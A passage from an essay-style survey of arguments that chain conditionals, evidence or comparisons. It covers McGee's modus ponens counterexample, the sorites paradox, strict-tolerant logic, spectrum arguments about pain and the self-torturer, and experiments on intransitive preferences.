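Many everyday chains still work because listeners supply the missing condition themselves. For example, if Anna missed her train, she would be late, and if she were late, the meeting would start without her. People hear "late" in the second step as "late because she missed the train", and the meeting would still start without her in that case. But if the person chairing the meeting always travels with Anna, both would be late, and the meeting might well wait.

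### McGee's counterexample to modus ponens

Modus ponens, the rule that takes "if p then q" and p to q, involves only one conditional and might seem safe from these problems. McGee (1985), in *A Counterexample to Modus Ponens*, argued that it fails when q is itself a conditional. Shortly before the American presidential election of 1980, polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan far ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter. John Anderson, whom McGee counts as another Republican, was a distant third. People who knew the polls had good reason to believe two things:

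- If a Republican wins, then if Reagan does not win, Anderson will.
- A Republican will win.

They had no reason to believe that if Reagan did not win, Anderson would, because Carter was much more likely to win in that case. Suppose the chances were 0.9 for Reagan, 0.09 for Carter and 0.01 for Anderson. The nested conditional is certain, because Reagan and Anderson are the only Republicans. A Republican wins with probability 0.91. But the probability that Anderson wins, given that Reagan does not, is only 0.01/0.1 = 0.1. If modus ponens were valid here, Adams's bound would require this probability to be at least 0.91.

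McGee's other cases have the same structure. He sees what looks like a large fish struggling in a net. He believes that it is a fish, and that if it is a fish, then if it has lungs, it is a lungfish. But if the animal turned out to have lungs, he would think it more likely to be a porpoise than a lungfish. In another case, Uncle Otto is digging for treasure in his backyard and will almost certainly find neither gold nor silver. If he doesn't find gold, then if he strikes it rich, it will be by finding silver. He won't find gold. But his chances of finding gold are no worse than his chances of finding silver, so there is no reason to think that if he strikes it rich, it will be by finding silver.

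The trouble comes from exportation, a rule that people follow without noticing. Anyone who accepts "if A and B, then C" also seems to accept "if A, then if B, then C". McGee proved that, under some modest further conditions, a conditional that obeys both exportation and modus ponens must be equivalent to the material conditional. On that reading, "if Reagan does not win, Anderson will" means only that one of the two will win, which does have a probability of 0.91, but hardly anyone would use the sentence to mean that. McGee concluded that modus ponens needs restricting, but his examples give no reason to doubt it for simple conditionals, which contain no further "if". The examples therefore offer little help to someone who wants to avoid the conclusion of an ordinary argument.

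The main reply distinguishes being confident of a premise from fully accepting it. Mandelkern (2020), in *A counterexample to modus ponenses*, traces this reply back at least to Over in 1987. Someone who is 91 per cent sure that a Republican will win still thinks Carter might. When she supposes that Reagan loses, the probability of a Republican win drops to 10 per cent, so she is no longer relying on her original premise. If a perfectly reliable oracle told her that a Republican would win, she would have to rule Carter out, leaving only Reagan and Anderson, and accept that if it is not Reagan, it is Anderson. On this view, modus ponens preserves full acceptance but need not preserve high confidence.

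Mandelkern accepts the reply for conditionals like McGee's but argues it fails for conditionals with "would". In one of his cases, a detective has two suspects in the killing of a Baroness, the gardener and the plumber. Mud and mown grass at the scene point to the gardener, who then confesses, so the detective is certain of his guilt. The wound could have come from a shovel or a wrench. The detective accepts that if the gardener had killed the Baroness, then if she had died by the wrench, the scene would have looked exactly as it does. But the detective need not accept that if the Baroness had died by the wrench, the scene would have looked exactly as it does. A wrench is a plumber's tool, and the plumber would probably have left grease.

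Paolo Santorio pointed out that in a parallel case of Mandelkern's, about a medical diagnosis, one can hear the conclusion as true by keeping the established fact fixed. In the Baroness's case, that would mean keeping the gardener's guilt fixed while changing the weapon. Mandelkern answers that the rule is still invalid, because a valid rule has to work on every reading that makes its premises acceptable, and on the more natural reading the detective accepts the premises but not the conclusion. Whoever is right about the logic, the two readings differ in whether an established fact stays fixed when the detective makes a new supposition.

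### Words that change between steps

Cheng (2025), in *Against Counterexamples to Hypothetical Syllogism*, argues that the supposed counterexamples to chaining conditionals depend on equivocation, the use of one expression in two senses. The Hoover argument fits this diagnosis fairly well, because "Communist" suggests a disloyal American in one premise and a loyal Soviet citizen in the other. If the premises spelt this out, they would have no shared term to link them.

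Rubin and Lo Guercio (2024), in *Revisiting McGee’s Counterexample to Modus Ponens*, similarly trace part of McGee's puzzle to the phrase "a Republican", which can mean any Republican or a specific one. Readers of the polls may well have had Reagan in mind. But Uncle Otto's case has the same structure and contains no such phrase. Ambiguity can't explain the penguin example either, since "bird" means the same thing in "penguins are birds" as in "birds usually fly". The same is true of the match example, since "a match that I strike" applies to wet and dry matches in the same sense.

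Shifts of meaning break other chains, especially when a word sets a standard. Rich people could give away half their income without hardship, and by world standards a nurse in London is rich. It doesn't follow that she could do the same, because "rich" covers many more people in the second claim than in the first. The phrase "morally significant" can change meaning in the same way from one line of Singer's argument to the next. Replacing the word with one definition throughout fixes the problem. If "rich" means "in the top tenth of world incomes", the claim that rich people could easily give away half their income looks plainly false.

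### Evidence for evidence

Evidential support does not chain either, as the example of the black card and the ace showed. A supports B if learning A makes B more probable. Roche gives a more extreme example, in which A supports B and B supports C, but A refutes C. Learning that a card is a heart raises the probability that it is red from 1/2 to 1. Learning that it is red raises the probability that it is a diamond from 1/4 to 1/2. But learning that it is a heart lowers the probability that it is a diamond to 0.

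The chain can fail even when the second step is valid, as Roche shows with a case adapted from the philosopher Fred Dretske. Suppose an animal in a zoo pen has a 0.9 chance of being a zebra, a 0.01 chance of being a cleverly disguised mule, and a 0.09 chance of being something that looks like neither. The animal looks like a zebra, which raises the chance that it is one to 0.9/0.91, or about 0.989. Being a zebra entails not being a disguised mule. Yet the chance that it is a disguised mule rises too, from 0.01 to about 0.011, so the animal's appearance is slight evidence against something that the zebra hypothesis entails. The conclusion "it is not a disguised mule" is still highly probable, as Adams's bound requires, but slightly less probable than before.

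Support does chain when B accounts for everything that A has to do with C. Philosophers then say that B screens off A from C, which means that once somebody knows whether B is true, learning A makes no further difference to C:

P(C|A and B) = P(C|B) and P(C|A and not-B) = P(C|not-B)

The philosopher Tomoji Shogenji identified this condition in *A Condition for Transitivity in Probabilistic Support* (2003). To see why it works, divide the cases where A is true into those where B is true and those where it is false. This gives

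P(C|A) = P(B|A) × P(C|A and B) + (1 − P(B|A)) × P(C|A and not-B)

Screening off allows one to drop A from the probabilities of C on the right, so that

P(C|A) = P(C|not-B) + P(B|A) × [P(C|B) − P(C|not-B)]

Dividing up all cases in the same way gives

P(C) = P(C|not-B) + P(B) × [P(C|B) − P(C|not-B)]

Subtracting the last line from the one before it leaves

P(C|A) − P(C) = [P(B|A) − P(B)] × [P(C|B) − P(C|not-B)]

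If A supports B and B supports C, both brackets are positive, so A supports C. Suppose a reliable witness reports that a card is red, which raises the probability of red from 0.5 to 0.95. Half of red cards and no black cards are hearts, so the report raises the probability of a heart from 0.25 to 0.475, an increase of 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225. In Roche's example, "red" does not screen off "heart" from "diamond", because the chance that a red card is a diamond still depends heavily on whether it is a heart.

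*Probabilistic Semantics and Defaults* (2013) observes that support usually weakens along a chain of steps. If we measure a step's strength as the probability of its conclusion when its premise is true minus the probability when its premise is false, then strengths multiply under screening off. Five steps of strength 0.8 therefore form a chain of strength only about 0.33.

*Transitivity and partial screening off* points out that disconfirmation is not transitive under the same condition. If A counts against B and B counts against C, both brackets are negative and their product is positive, so A counts in favour of C. For example, when there are two suspects, an alibi for one counts against that suspect's guilt and therefore in favour of the other's.

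Shogenji thought that screening off usually holds for testimony, memory and perception. A witness's report, for example, bears on further questions mainly through whether it is true. But he noted an exception. Suppose the Dalai Lama's living in India makes it more likely that he speaks Hindi. If he says in Hindi that he lives there, his use of Hindi is further evidence that he speaks it, whether or not the statement is true. Roche showed that support still chains in such cases, because it is enough that A does not make C less probable, both when B is known to be true and when B is known to be false. The heart example fails even this weaker condition, because a red card that is a heart cannot be a diamond.

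### Checking a step in its place

A reasoner can guard against most of these failures by asking at each step, "Would I still accept this step with everything earlier held fixed?" For valid steps the answer is always yes, so a reader can check that line forty of a proof follows from line thirty-nine without rereading the earlier lines. The question matters for steps that depend on words such as "usually", "would" or "suggests". In a chain of suppositions, asking it means putting every earlier supposition into the "if" clause of the next step. With evidence, it means asking whether the original evidence bears on the conclusion other than through the middle claim. With an argument like McGee's, it means asking whether one would keep the premise after supposing the "if" clause of the conclusion. Steps that pass this test can still be doubtful, and those doubts add up along the chain.

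Singer's reader should apply the test to the principle in his second line. She may have accepted it because of the child in the pond, as a rule that usually holds. She should ask whether she accepts it when the people in danger are thousands of miles away and millions of others could help them. If she doesn't, she is treating famine relief as an exception, like penguins among birds, and she needs to explain what makes it one.

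## Long series of small steps in vagueness and ethics

Some arguments repeat one small step hundreds or thousands of times. No single step seems open to objection, yet the last line is plainly false. The oldest example is the sorites, named after the Greek word for a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) credits it to Eubulides, who lived in the fourth century BC. In its simplest form it runs:

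- One grain of wheat does not make a heap.
- If one grain does not make a heap, two grains do not.
- If two grains do not make a heap, three grains do not.
- The same goes for every further grain, up to: if 999,999 grains do not make a heap, a million grains do not.
- So a million grains do not make a heap.

Accepting the conclusion does not solve the problem, because the argument also works in reverse. A million grains make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, so a single grain makes a heap. Anyone who accepted both arguments would have to hold that every number of grains both does and does not make a heap. In Edgington's everyday versions, it never matters whether an unwelcome task gets done today or tomorrow, and one more chocolate never matters to a dieter's weight.

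Adams's bound helps explain why the premises are so hard to doubt. If someone is certain that one grain is not a heap and that a million grains are, their doubts about the 999,999 conditionals must sum to at least 1. If those doubts are spread evenly, each can be as small as about one in a million, which nobody would notice. But the bound does not explain what is wrong with any of the conditionals, and philosophers disagree about that.

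### Where the heap argument might fail

Epistemicists think that one conditional is false. They hold that "heap" has a sharp boundary, at perhaps 4,217 grains, and that nobody can find out where it is. Timothy Williamson, the view's best-known defender, holds that the way people use a word fixes its boundary, but in a way too complicated for anyone to work out. He adds that knowledge needs a margin for error. People can know that a pile is a heap only if slightly smaller piles are heaps too, so nobody can know that the smallest heap is a heap. The view keeps classical logic intact, but even its supporters admit that it is hard to believe.

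Supervaluationists think that nobody has settled where the boundary lies. On their view, there are many acceptable ways to make "heap" precise, and a sentence is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Each way makes exactly one conditional false, but which one varies, so some conditionals are not true although none is false. The general claim that one more grain never produces a heap is false, because it fails wherever the line is drawn. Oddly, it is therefore true that some number of grains is the largest that does not make a heap, although this is not true of any particular number.

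Other philosophers hold that truth comes in degrees. Suppose that "n grains do not make a heap" is completely true for one grain and becomes less true by the same amount with each added grain, until it is completely false for a million. On a standard rule, a conditional falls short of complete truth by as much as its main clause is less true than its "if" clause. Each conditional in the heap argument is then true to a degree of about 0.999999. If a valid argument is one that preserves complete truth, the heap argument is valid, but its conditionals are not completely true.

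Kenton Machina proposed instead that a valid argument's conclusion must be at least as true as its least true premise. Modus ponens is invalid under this definition. At its second use in the heap argument, both premises are true to a degree of about 0.999999, but the conclusion, that three grains do not make a heap, is true only to a degree of about 0.999998. Degrees of truth suit the gradual change from grains to heap, but nobody has a good way to decide what the numbers should be.

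### Strict and tolerant truth

In *Tolerant, Classical, Strict* (2012), Cobreros, Egré and colleagues accept every step of a sorites but deny that the steps can be chained. Their theory starts from similarity, which is not transitive. Ann may look the same height as Ben, and Ben the same height as Carl, even though Ann looks taller than Carl.

Imagine ten people in a row, each slightly shorter than the one before, so that only neighbours look the same height. Someone who has to divide the row into tall and not tall draws a line after the fifth person. The line gives two further standards. People are tolerantly tall if they look the same height as somebody on the tall side of the line. They are strictly tall if everybody who looks the same height as them is on the tall side. (People count as looking the same height as themselves.)

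| | Persons 1–4 | Person 5 | Person 6 | Persons 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly tall | yes | no | no | no |
| On the tall side of the line | yes | yes | no | no |
| Tolerantly tall | yes | yes | yes | no |

"Not tall" is tolerantly true of anyone who is not strictly tall. Both "tall" and "not tall" are therefore tolerantly true of persons 5 and 6, which makes them borderline cases.

In strict-tolerant logic, an argument is valid if the strict truth of its premises guarantees at least the tolerant truth of its conclusion. The step "this person is tall, the next person looks the same height, so the next person is tall" meets this standard. If its premises are strictly true, the next person must be on the tall side of the line, and is therefore tolerantly tall. This holds wherever the step occurs in the row.

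Suppose the chain starts from person 4, who is strictly tall. Person 5 looks the same height and is on the tall side of the line. Person 6 looks the same height as person 5, and so is tolerantly tall. But person 7 is not tall by any standard. The step from person 6 to person 7 is valid like the others, but it guarantees its conclusion only if its premise is strictly true, and the earlier steps show only that person 6 is tolerantly tall. In general, the reasoner can rely on a strictly true starting premise for two places along the row, but no further.

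This gives up even the cut rule, which default reasoning keeps. Given the facts about who looks like whom, "person 4 is tall" entails "person 6 is tall", and the two together entail "person 7 is tall", but "person 4 is tall" alone does not entail "person 7 is tall". Keeping the earlier premises does not help, because the problem is the standard that the intermediate conclusion meets.

A defender of the sorites might add the general premise that anyone who looks the same height as a tall person is tall. The argument is then classically valid, and all classically valid arguments are valid in strict-tolerant logic. But the added premise is never strictly true of a row that starts with tall people and ends with short ones. It is always tolerantly true, and Cobreros and colleagues think it seems right because people interpret a sentence in the strongest sense in which it could be true, which here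 is the tolerant sense.

One objection is that a relation that is not transitive should not be called "validity". Michael Dummett held that transitivity is essential to any notion of proof. Cobreros and colleagues regard the name as a matter of terminology. They also provide a proof procedure that labels each sentence strict, classical or tolerant and searches for a counterexample. They report that it finds one whenever an argument is invalid.

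The procedure answers only part of Dummett's worry. It lets people check whole arguments, but people also use proofs to establish results they can rely on later without going back to the beginning, and here they would have to remember which standard each result met. But when arguments make no claims about similarity or identity, strict-tolerant logic accepts exactly the ones that classical logic accepts, and they can be chained together as usual.

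The theory's other drawbacks seem larger to me than the loss of chaining. The principle that people who look alike are alike in tallness is true only by a standard that also makes "person 5 is tall and not tall" true. The theory also starts from a sharp line and treats exactly two people in the row as borderline, although "borderline" seems as vague as "tall".

Some evidence suggests that people use more than one standard. Cobreros and colleagues describe an experiment in which Sam Alxatib and Jeffry Pelletier showed people a picture of five men of different heights. When asked about the man of middle height, who was 5 feet 11 inches, 44.7 per cent agreed that he was "tall and not tall", and 53.9 per cent that he was "neither tall nor not tall". Among those who called him tall and not tall, only 2.9 per cent also agreed to "tall" and to "not tall" when asked about each separately, while 32.4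 per cent rejected both. Those who rejected both had accepted the joint claim but not its parts, which is the reverse of the preface paradox.

Serchuk, Hargreaves and Zach found less tolerance for contradictions. They described a woman, Susan, as between the clearly rich and the clearly not rich. More than 55 per cent of participants called "Susan is rich and Susan is not rich" false, and about 19 per cent called it true. Participants had more answers to choose from than in the earlier study and saw no picture, which may explain the difference. Both studies concern single cases, so they support the idea of two standards better than they support a logic without chaining.

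### Pains that become milder and longer

Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin use long series to argue that "better than" is not transitive. Rachels's example, as quoted by Carlson, in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, has 26 outcomes for one person:

- A: one year of excruciating agony
- B: 100 years of slightly less intense pain
- C: 10,000 years of pain slightly less intense than in B
- and so on, with each pain slightly milder and 100 times as long, until
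- Z: 10^50 years of very mild pain.

B seems worse than A, because 100 times as much pain outweighs a small drop in intensity. For the same reason, every later outcome seems worse than the one before. If "worse than" is transitive, Z is worse than A. But Rachels thinks that Z is better than A. In Temkin's version, the durations double at each step, from two years of torture to a hangnail that lasts thousands of years or more. Temkin also finds it unbelievable that the hangnail is worse than the torture.

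The argument rests on three claims. Any pain is better than one that is only a little milder but lasts much longer. A series of pains, each slightly milder than the last, leads from torture to mild discomfort. Mild discomfort is better than a long period of torture, however long the discomfort lasts. These claims cannot all be true if "better than" is transitive.

Small cuts in intensity can make a severe pain mild in fairly few steps. If each step removes 1 per cent of the remaining intensity, n steps leave 0.99^n of it, and the pain first falls below 1 per cent of its original intensity after 459 steps. If the pain lasted one year at the start and doubled in length at each step, it would by then last more than 10^138 years. Rachels's series has only 25 steps, so each would have to cut the intensity by about 17 per cent to end at 1 per cent, and a cut of that size is not slight.

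These series resemble the sorites, but their steps are better justified. One grain seems to make no difference to whether something is a heap, whereas 99 extra years of agony clearly make a life worse. Asgeirsson, in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, argues that weakening validity, which blocks the sorites, would not block Temkin's argument. In strict-tolerant logic, for example, if transitivity and every comparison between neighbours are strictly true, it follows at least tolerantly that Z is worse than A, so anyone who wants to avoid this conclusion has to reject a premise.

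### The self-torturer

The philosopher Warren Quinn described a related case in 1990. A woman, whom later writers call Alice, wears a device that passes an electric current through her body. Its dial has settings from 0 (no current) to 1,000. She may first try out all the settings. Each week after that, she can turn the dial up by one setting and receive $10,000, but she can never turn it back. Quinn supposed that she cannot feel any difference between neighbouring settings, so she always seems to have a good reason to go one further. After 1,000 weeks she has $10 million but is in such terrible pain that she would gladly return all the money to go back to 0.

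Voorhoeve and Binmore, in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, reply that neighbouring settings cannot all feel the same. Suppose Alice keeps a diary of how often each setting causes no discomfort, slight discomfort, great pain and so on. If every setting had the same record as the one before, setting 1,000 would have the same record as setting 0, and she would feel no pain there. So the record must change somewhere, perhaps from no discomfort 82 per cent of the time to 81 per cent.

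Alice does not need unusually fine senses for this. Even a crude meter that shows only whole kilovolts will jump from 0 to 1 at some point if the voltage rises in tiny increments. Voorhoeve and Binmore also allow that she might be unable to tell two neighbouring settings apart when she moves back and forth between them, since how a current feels may depend on the current just before it. She could fail to tell any neighbouring pair apart in this way and still suffer more as she goes up the dial.

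A revised version of the case, due to Carlson, makes the differences in pain very slight but real. Alice may now be using a shortcut that psychologists have observed in many kinds of choice:

1. If one option is better in every respect, choose it.
2. If the options are similar in one respect but not in another, ignore the respect in which they are similar.
3. Otherwise, decide in some other way.

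When Alice compares adjacent settings, she treats the pain as similar, ignores it and takes the money. But when she compares setting 0 with setting 1,000, the pain differs so much that it determines her choice. Amos Tversky used the same pattern to get people to make circular choices between gambles. Alice's shortcut saves effort because she compares pain with pain and money with money, and never has to decide how much pain $10,000 is worth. Voorhoeve and Binmore think that reasonable people would change their preferences once they saw what the shortcut leads to.

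If Alice would return $10 million to escape all the pain, then avoiding it is worth more than $10 million to her. That averages more than $10,000 for each of the 1,000 steps, so at least one step was a bad bargain. This argument assumes that she can measure the harm of each step in money and add the results, which someone who rejects transitivity would dispute.

People can make the same mistake with Singer's modest principle. Giving £10 sacrifices nothing morally significant, and neither does giving another £10, but someone who does this a few thousand times might lose their home. People who apply the principle to each gift separately will end up giving about as much as Singer's stronger principle demands. They can stop earlier only if they apply it to everything they give in a year or a lifetime.

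### Whether the series reaches the mild end

Voorhoeve and Binmore had raised a different objection in 2003. *Defending Transitivity Against Zeno's Paradox* compared the pain series to Zeno's puzzle about Achilles, who seems unable to catch a tortoise because he must first cover infinitely many ever shorter distances. The steps in the pain series might also keep shrinking, so that the series never reaches its end.

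Suppose torture has an intensity of 100 and a hangnail an intensity of 1, and that no amount of pain at 10 or below is as bad as any pain above 10. Suppose also that a pain above 10 is always better than some slightly milder pain, still above 10, that lasts much longer. A series of steps could then lower the intensity from 100 to 55, to 32.5, to 21.25, halving the distance to 10 each time. Smaller steps would follow the same pattern. Each outcome is worse than the last, but the intensity never reaches 10, so the hangnail is still better than the torture and transitivity is not violated.

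Carlson answers that Rachels and Temkin can require steps of a fixed size. They can also point out that people cannot distinguish infinitely many levels of pain. If each step cuts the intensity by 1 per cent, the series crosses 10 at step 230, when it falls from about 10.01 to 9.91. A defender of transitivity then has to claim that no length of time at 9.91 could be as bad as a year at 10.01. The objection shows that the argument needs careful wording, but it does not make this claim easier to believe.

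Christopher Knapp and Mozaffar Qizilbash appeal to vagueness to make the break less abrupt. They suggest that a longer but milder pain may fail to be worse when the step crosses from awful to not awful. Since "awful" is vague, nobody can say which step crosses the line, just as nobody can say which grain makes a heap. Handfield, in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, doubts that this works, because two pains may both be borderline awful while one is definitely worse than the other.

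### Which judgement to give up

Temkin thinks giving up transitivity deserves serious consideration, though he does not claim to have proved it right. His main explanation is that different things matter in different comparisons. Duration matters most when comparing two similar pains, while intensity matters most when comparing torture with a hangnail. If goodness depended on the comparison in this way, there would be no reason to expect a single ranking.

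Handfield's main complaint is that this leaves people without guidance. Someone who had to choose one outcome from the series would find each worse than some other. She might conclude that they were all equally reasonable choices, pick one at random and end up being tortured. She might also pay for a series of trades that led back to where she began, a problem known as a money pump. Temkin replies that choosing whatever is better at each moment is a poor rule anyway, since people who followed it would never give up smoking. But Handfield asks what better rule would stop a person with these preferences from choosing torture, and he finds no adequate answer in Temkin or Rachels. *Betterness, Spectrum Cases and the Challenge to Transitivity in Axiology* argues that there are several ways to pick the best outcome in such a series, and that none depends on whether transitivity holds. If so, people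 can decide what to choose before deciding whether transitivity holds, and the series puts less pressure on them to abandon it.

Alastair Norcross and Michael Huemer keep transitivity and accept that enough mild pain would be worse than torture. Norcross argued in 1997 that enough headaches could outweigh a death, and noted that people already trade lives for convenience when they reject lower speed limits. How surprising the conclusion about torture is depends on how long the mild pain has to last. If the badness of a pain were its intensity times its length, a year of torture would be less bad than 101 years of pain at 1 per cent of the intensity, which most people would deny. The conclusion is easier to accept if the mild pain has to last 10^138 years, because nobody can imagine such a period. Handfield thinks people's judgements about such long durations are unreliable because their imagination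 is too limited.

Handfield therefore constructs a shorter series, with 12 outcomes that range from excruciating torture through food poisoning, flu, a migraine and a bee sting to a mosquito bite. He imagines someone who agrees to most of the comparisons but can't decide between some neighbours, such as the flu and the migraine. This person keeps whichever one they already have, even when offered a small bonus to switch. Handfield concludes that neither outcome is better and that they are not equally good, since if they were, the bonus would make switching better. He calls such outcomes incommensurate.

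There must be at least two such gaps. With only one, the remaining comparisons would form a chain. The migraine would be better than the sprained ankle, and so on down to the mosquito bite, which would be better than torture, and from torture the chain would lead back to the flu. By transitivity, the migraine would be better than the flu after all. Suppose the second gap lies between mild torture and the next outcome, food poisoning with a sprained ankle. Then exactly two outcomes have nothing better than them, the migraine and the food poisoning with a sprained ankle. The person can reasonably choose either and has a clear reason to avoid torture.

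Handfield gives a good reason to look for the mistake among the steps, though he does not claim to know where the gaps are and his subject is imaginary. The claim about longer and milder pains has to be right about every pair of neighbours in the series, while the judgement that a mosquito bite is better than torture compares a single pair of very different things. Pummer also thinks there are strong independent reasons to reject the combination of claims that Temkin sets against transitivity.

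Adams's bound shows how little doubt this requires. If someone is certain of transitivity and 90 per cent sure that Z is better than A, her doubts about Rachels's 25 steps must add up to at least 0.9, but she could still be about 96 per cent sure of each step. In the series with 459 steps, she could be 99.8 per cent sure of each. She could not spread her doubt like this if she thought that the steps must be all right or all wrong, because she would then have to be 90 per cent sure that each was wrong. But she could if she thought that the series crosses one important line and did not know where. Of the available responses, I think this one requires the smallest change in what people believe.

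### Bias and noise

If some step is wrong, there should be a reason people miss it. Voorhoeve (2008), in *Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example to the acyclicity of 'better than'*, suggests that people use Alice's shortcut here too, treating neighbouring pains as equally intense and judging only by duration. He combines this with research on how people evaluate painful episodes and concludes that the judgements deserve suspicion.

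The economist Robin Hanson gives a more general reason for suspicion in *Intransitivity Is Invisible*. Suppose one in a million people who look at the clouds mistakenly think they see an alien spaceship, and one in a billion really does see one. Learning about the real spaceships from such reports would take an enormous amount of data. Hanson thinks moral intuitions are also very unreliable, because they vary with the culture, the person, the moment and the wording of the question. Errors alone would then produce many intransitive judgements, even if the moral truth were transitive.

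Random errors can make a person's judgements look intransitive even when the options have a true ranking. Suppose a person compares three ranked options in pairs and gets each of the three comparisons wrong with probability e, independently of the others. The judgements form a circle if only the comparison of best with worst is wrong, or if only that comparison is right. The total probability of a circle is (1 − e)²e + e²(1 − e), which simplifies to e(1 − e). With an error rate of 10 per cent, 9 per cent of such triples would look intransitive. If one triple in 1,000 really were intransitive, fewer than 1 in 100 of the apparent circles would be real.

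Hanson claims that random errors would produce about as much intransitivity as people's judgements show, but he cites no study. His argument also works better for options chosen at random than for the pain series, where Temkin offers an explanation of why transitivity should fail. Random errors should disappear when people think again or consult each other. Handfield has thought hard about these comparisons and rejects Temkin's conclusion, yet he agrees that every step in a fine enough series seems very plausible. A bias that most people share explains this better than random error does.

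## Comparisons that run in a circle

Temkin explained cycles among pains by supposing that different things matter in different comparisons. A cycle can also arise when the standards never change, if a person has at least three of them and prefers whichever option wins on more. Imagine someone choosing a flat by rent, size and location:

| | Rent | Size | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | best | middle | worst |
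| Flat B | middle | worst | best |
| Flat C | worst | best | middle |

Suppose a woman comparing three flats, two at a time, prefers whichever is better on more criteria. A beats B on rent and size, B beats C on rent and location, and C beats A on size and location. She therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Each criterion ranks the flats consistently, and the circle appears only when she counts how many criteria each flat wins. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same pattern in voting in 1785, showing that majority preferences can form a circle even when every voter has a clear ranking.

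A renter who compares flats two at a time by counting which wins on more criteria ignores how large each win is. If she instead gave each flat marks for rent, size and location and added them up, her preferences could not run in a circle, because each flat would have a single total. But she would then have to decide how many square metres are worth a shorter walk to the station, which she can avoid by counting wins.

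In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May tested this on 62 college students, who chose between three imaginary marriage partners two at a time. The first was very intelligent, plain and well off, the second was intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and the third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. The first beats the second on intelligence and wealth, the second beats the third on intelligence and looks, and the third beats the first on looks and wealth. Seventeen students chose in this circle and none in the reverse one, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2023) treats May's result as a cycle in the group's totals, like Condorcet's. The group's majorities did form a circle, but so did the individual choices of those 17 students.

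The economist Gordon Tullock objected that May's subjects could still rank all three candidates. But if a student's three pairwise choices form a circle, any ranking contradicts at least one of them. If the students could rank all three, they had a second way of judging, which they used when they saw the candidates together. We would still need to explain why they did not use it on the pairs.

### Tversky's gambles

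Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to show that people's cycles can be consistent and predictable. In his additive-difference model, a person compares options x and y one attribute at a time, and finds x at least as good as y when

φ1(u1(x1) − u1(y1)) + … + φn(un(xn) − un(yn)) ≥ 0

Here u1 turns an amount of the first attribute into a value, and φ1 sets how much a difference in that value counts. A difference of a given size counts as much against x as for it, so φ1(−d) = −φ1(d). If every φ simply multiplies by a fixed weight, the formula compares two weighted totals, and no cycle is possible. Cycles become possible when large differences count for more or less than in proportion to their size. Counting wins is the extreme case, because a huge difference then counts no more than a tiny one.

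Tversky used five gambles, each with one prize and otherwise nothing:

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 7/24 | 8/24 | 9/24 | 10/24 | 11/24 |
| Prize | $5.00 | $4.75 | $4.50 | $4.25 | $4.00 |
| Average winnings | $1.46 | $1.58 | $1.69 | $1.77 | $1.83 |

He showed the chances as sectors of a wheel, which made a difference of one twenty-fourth hard to see, while the difference between $5.00 and $4.75 was obvious. Suppose that a difference of k steps counts k for prizes and 0.4k² for chances. Between neighbours, the difference in prize counts 1 and the difference in chance 0.4, so the person prefers a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e. Between a and e, the difference in prize counts 4 and the difference in chance 6.4, so she prefers e to a. Alice, the self-torturer, chose in a similar way when she ignored the difference in pain between neighbouring settings.

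Eighteen people volunteered. After a screening session, Tversky kept the eight who seemed most likely to choose in circles. Each of them chose between the two gambles in each pair 20 times, with other gambles in between to make earlier answers harder to remember. People did not always give the same answer, so he counted someone as preferring x to y if they chose x more than half the time. By that standard, almost all of the eight violated transitivity at least once. Because of the screening, the experiment could show that some people choose in circles, but not how common they are.

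Even that conclusion held only until 1985, when Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the data with better statistics and found just one significant violation. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) explain in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* that the original analysis had not allowed each participant to have a different true order.

### Changing one's mind without choosing in circles

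Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) introduce a deeper objection in *Transitivity of Preferences* with a story. A student meets his supervisor three times a week and each time offers her two of three places: the alumni centre (A), the business library (B) or the coffee shop (C). Over months, she picks A over B two times in three, B over C two times in three, and C over A two times in three. He begins to doubt that she is rational. She explains that she always picks whichever place is nearer to her last class, which puts them in the order ABC on Mondays, BCA on Wednesdays and CAB on Fridays. Her ranking was transitive at every moment, and the circle appears only because he combined her choices from different days.

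Tversky's participants might have been like her. Someone who feels cautious in one round and greedy in the next also switches between orders, and her most frequent choices can form a cycle even though she never held a circular preference.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore proposed a different test. Write P(AB) for the proportion of times that a person chooses A over B. If she has some transitive ranking at each moment, then however often she changes it,

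P(AB) + P(BC) − P(AC) ≤ 1

This is Adams's bound again, because "A ranks above B" and "B ranks above C" entail "A ranks above C". Here the bound is 1 − P(AC) ≤ [1 − P(AB)] + [1 − P(BC)], which rearranges to the test. The supervisor barely passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Her colleague picks A over B 90 per cent of the time, B over C 90 per cent of the time, and A over C 70 per cent of the time. His usual choices fit the order ABC, but his total is 1.1, so he fails. He therefore cannot be choosing the nearest place each time, whatever his movements around the campus.

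Six of Tversky's eight participants failed the test somewhere, but only one failed by clearly more than chance would explain, and one other was on the borderline. Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 students whom they had not screened. They used the old gambles with prizes adjusted for inflation, a set with equal average winnings, and a set with prizes such as coffees and film rentals, which gave 54 sets of choices. Twenty-three passed the test everywhere, and only two failed it significantly, about as many as chance alone would produce. Both failures came from the same student and were significant at the 1 per cent level, so that student may be a real exception. Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of intransitive preferences.

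However, the test can miss real cycles. Suppose that half the time a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and half the time she prefers the reverse of all three. Her preferences always run in a circle, but all three proportions are one half, so she passes with a total of 0.5. Someone whose preferences never run in a circle can also fail the test. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe a person who always ranks A above B above C but makes mistakes, 5 per cent of the time on each neighbouring pair and 25 per cent of the time on A and C. She fails with a total of 0.95 + 0.95 − 0.75 = 1.15. This pattern would be unusual, because people usually make fewer mistakes between options that are far apart, but it shows that the test assumes choices free of error.

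### Gambles built to produce cycles

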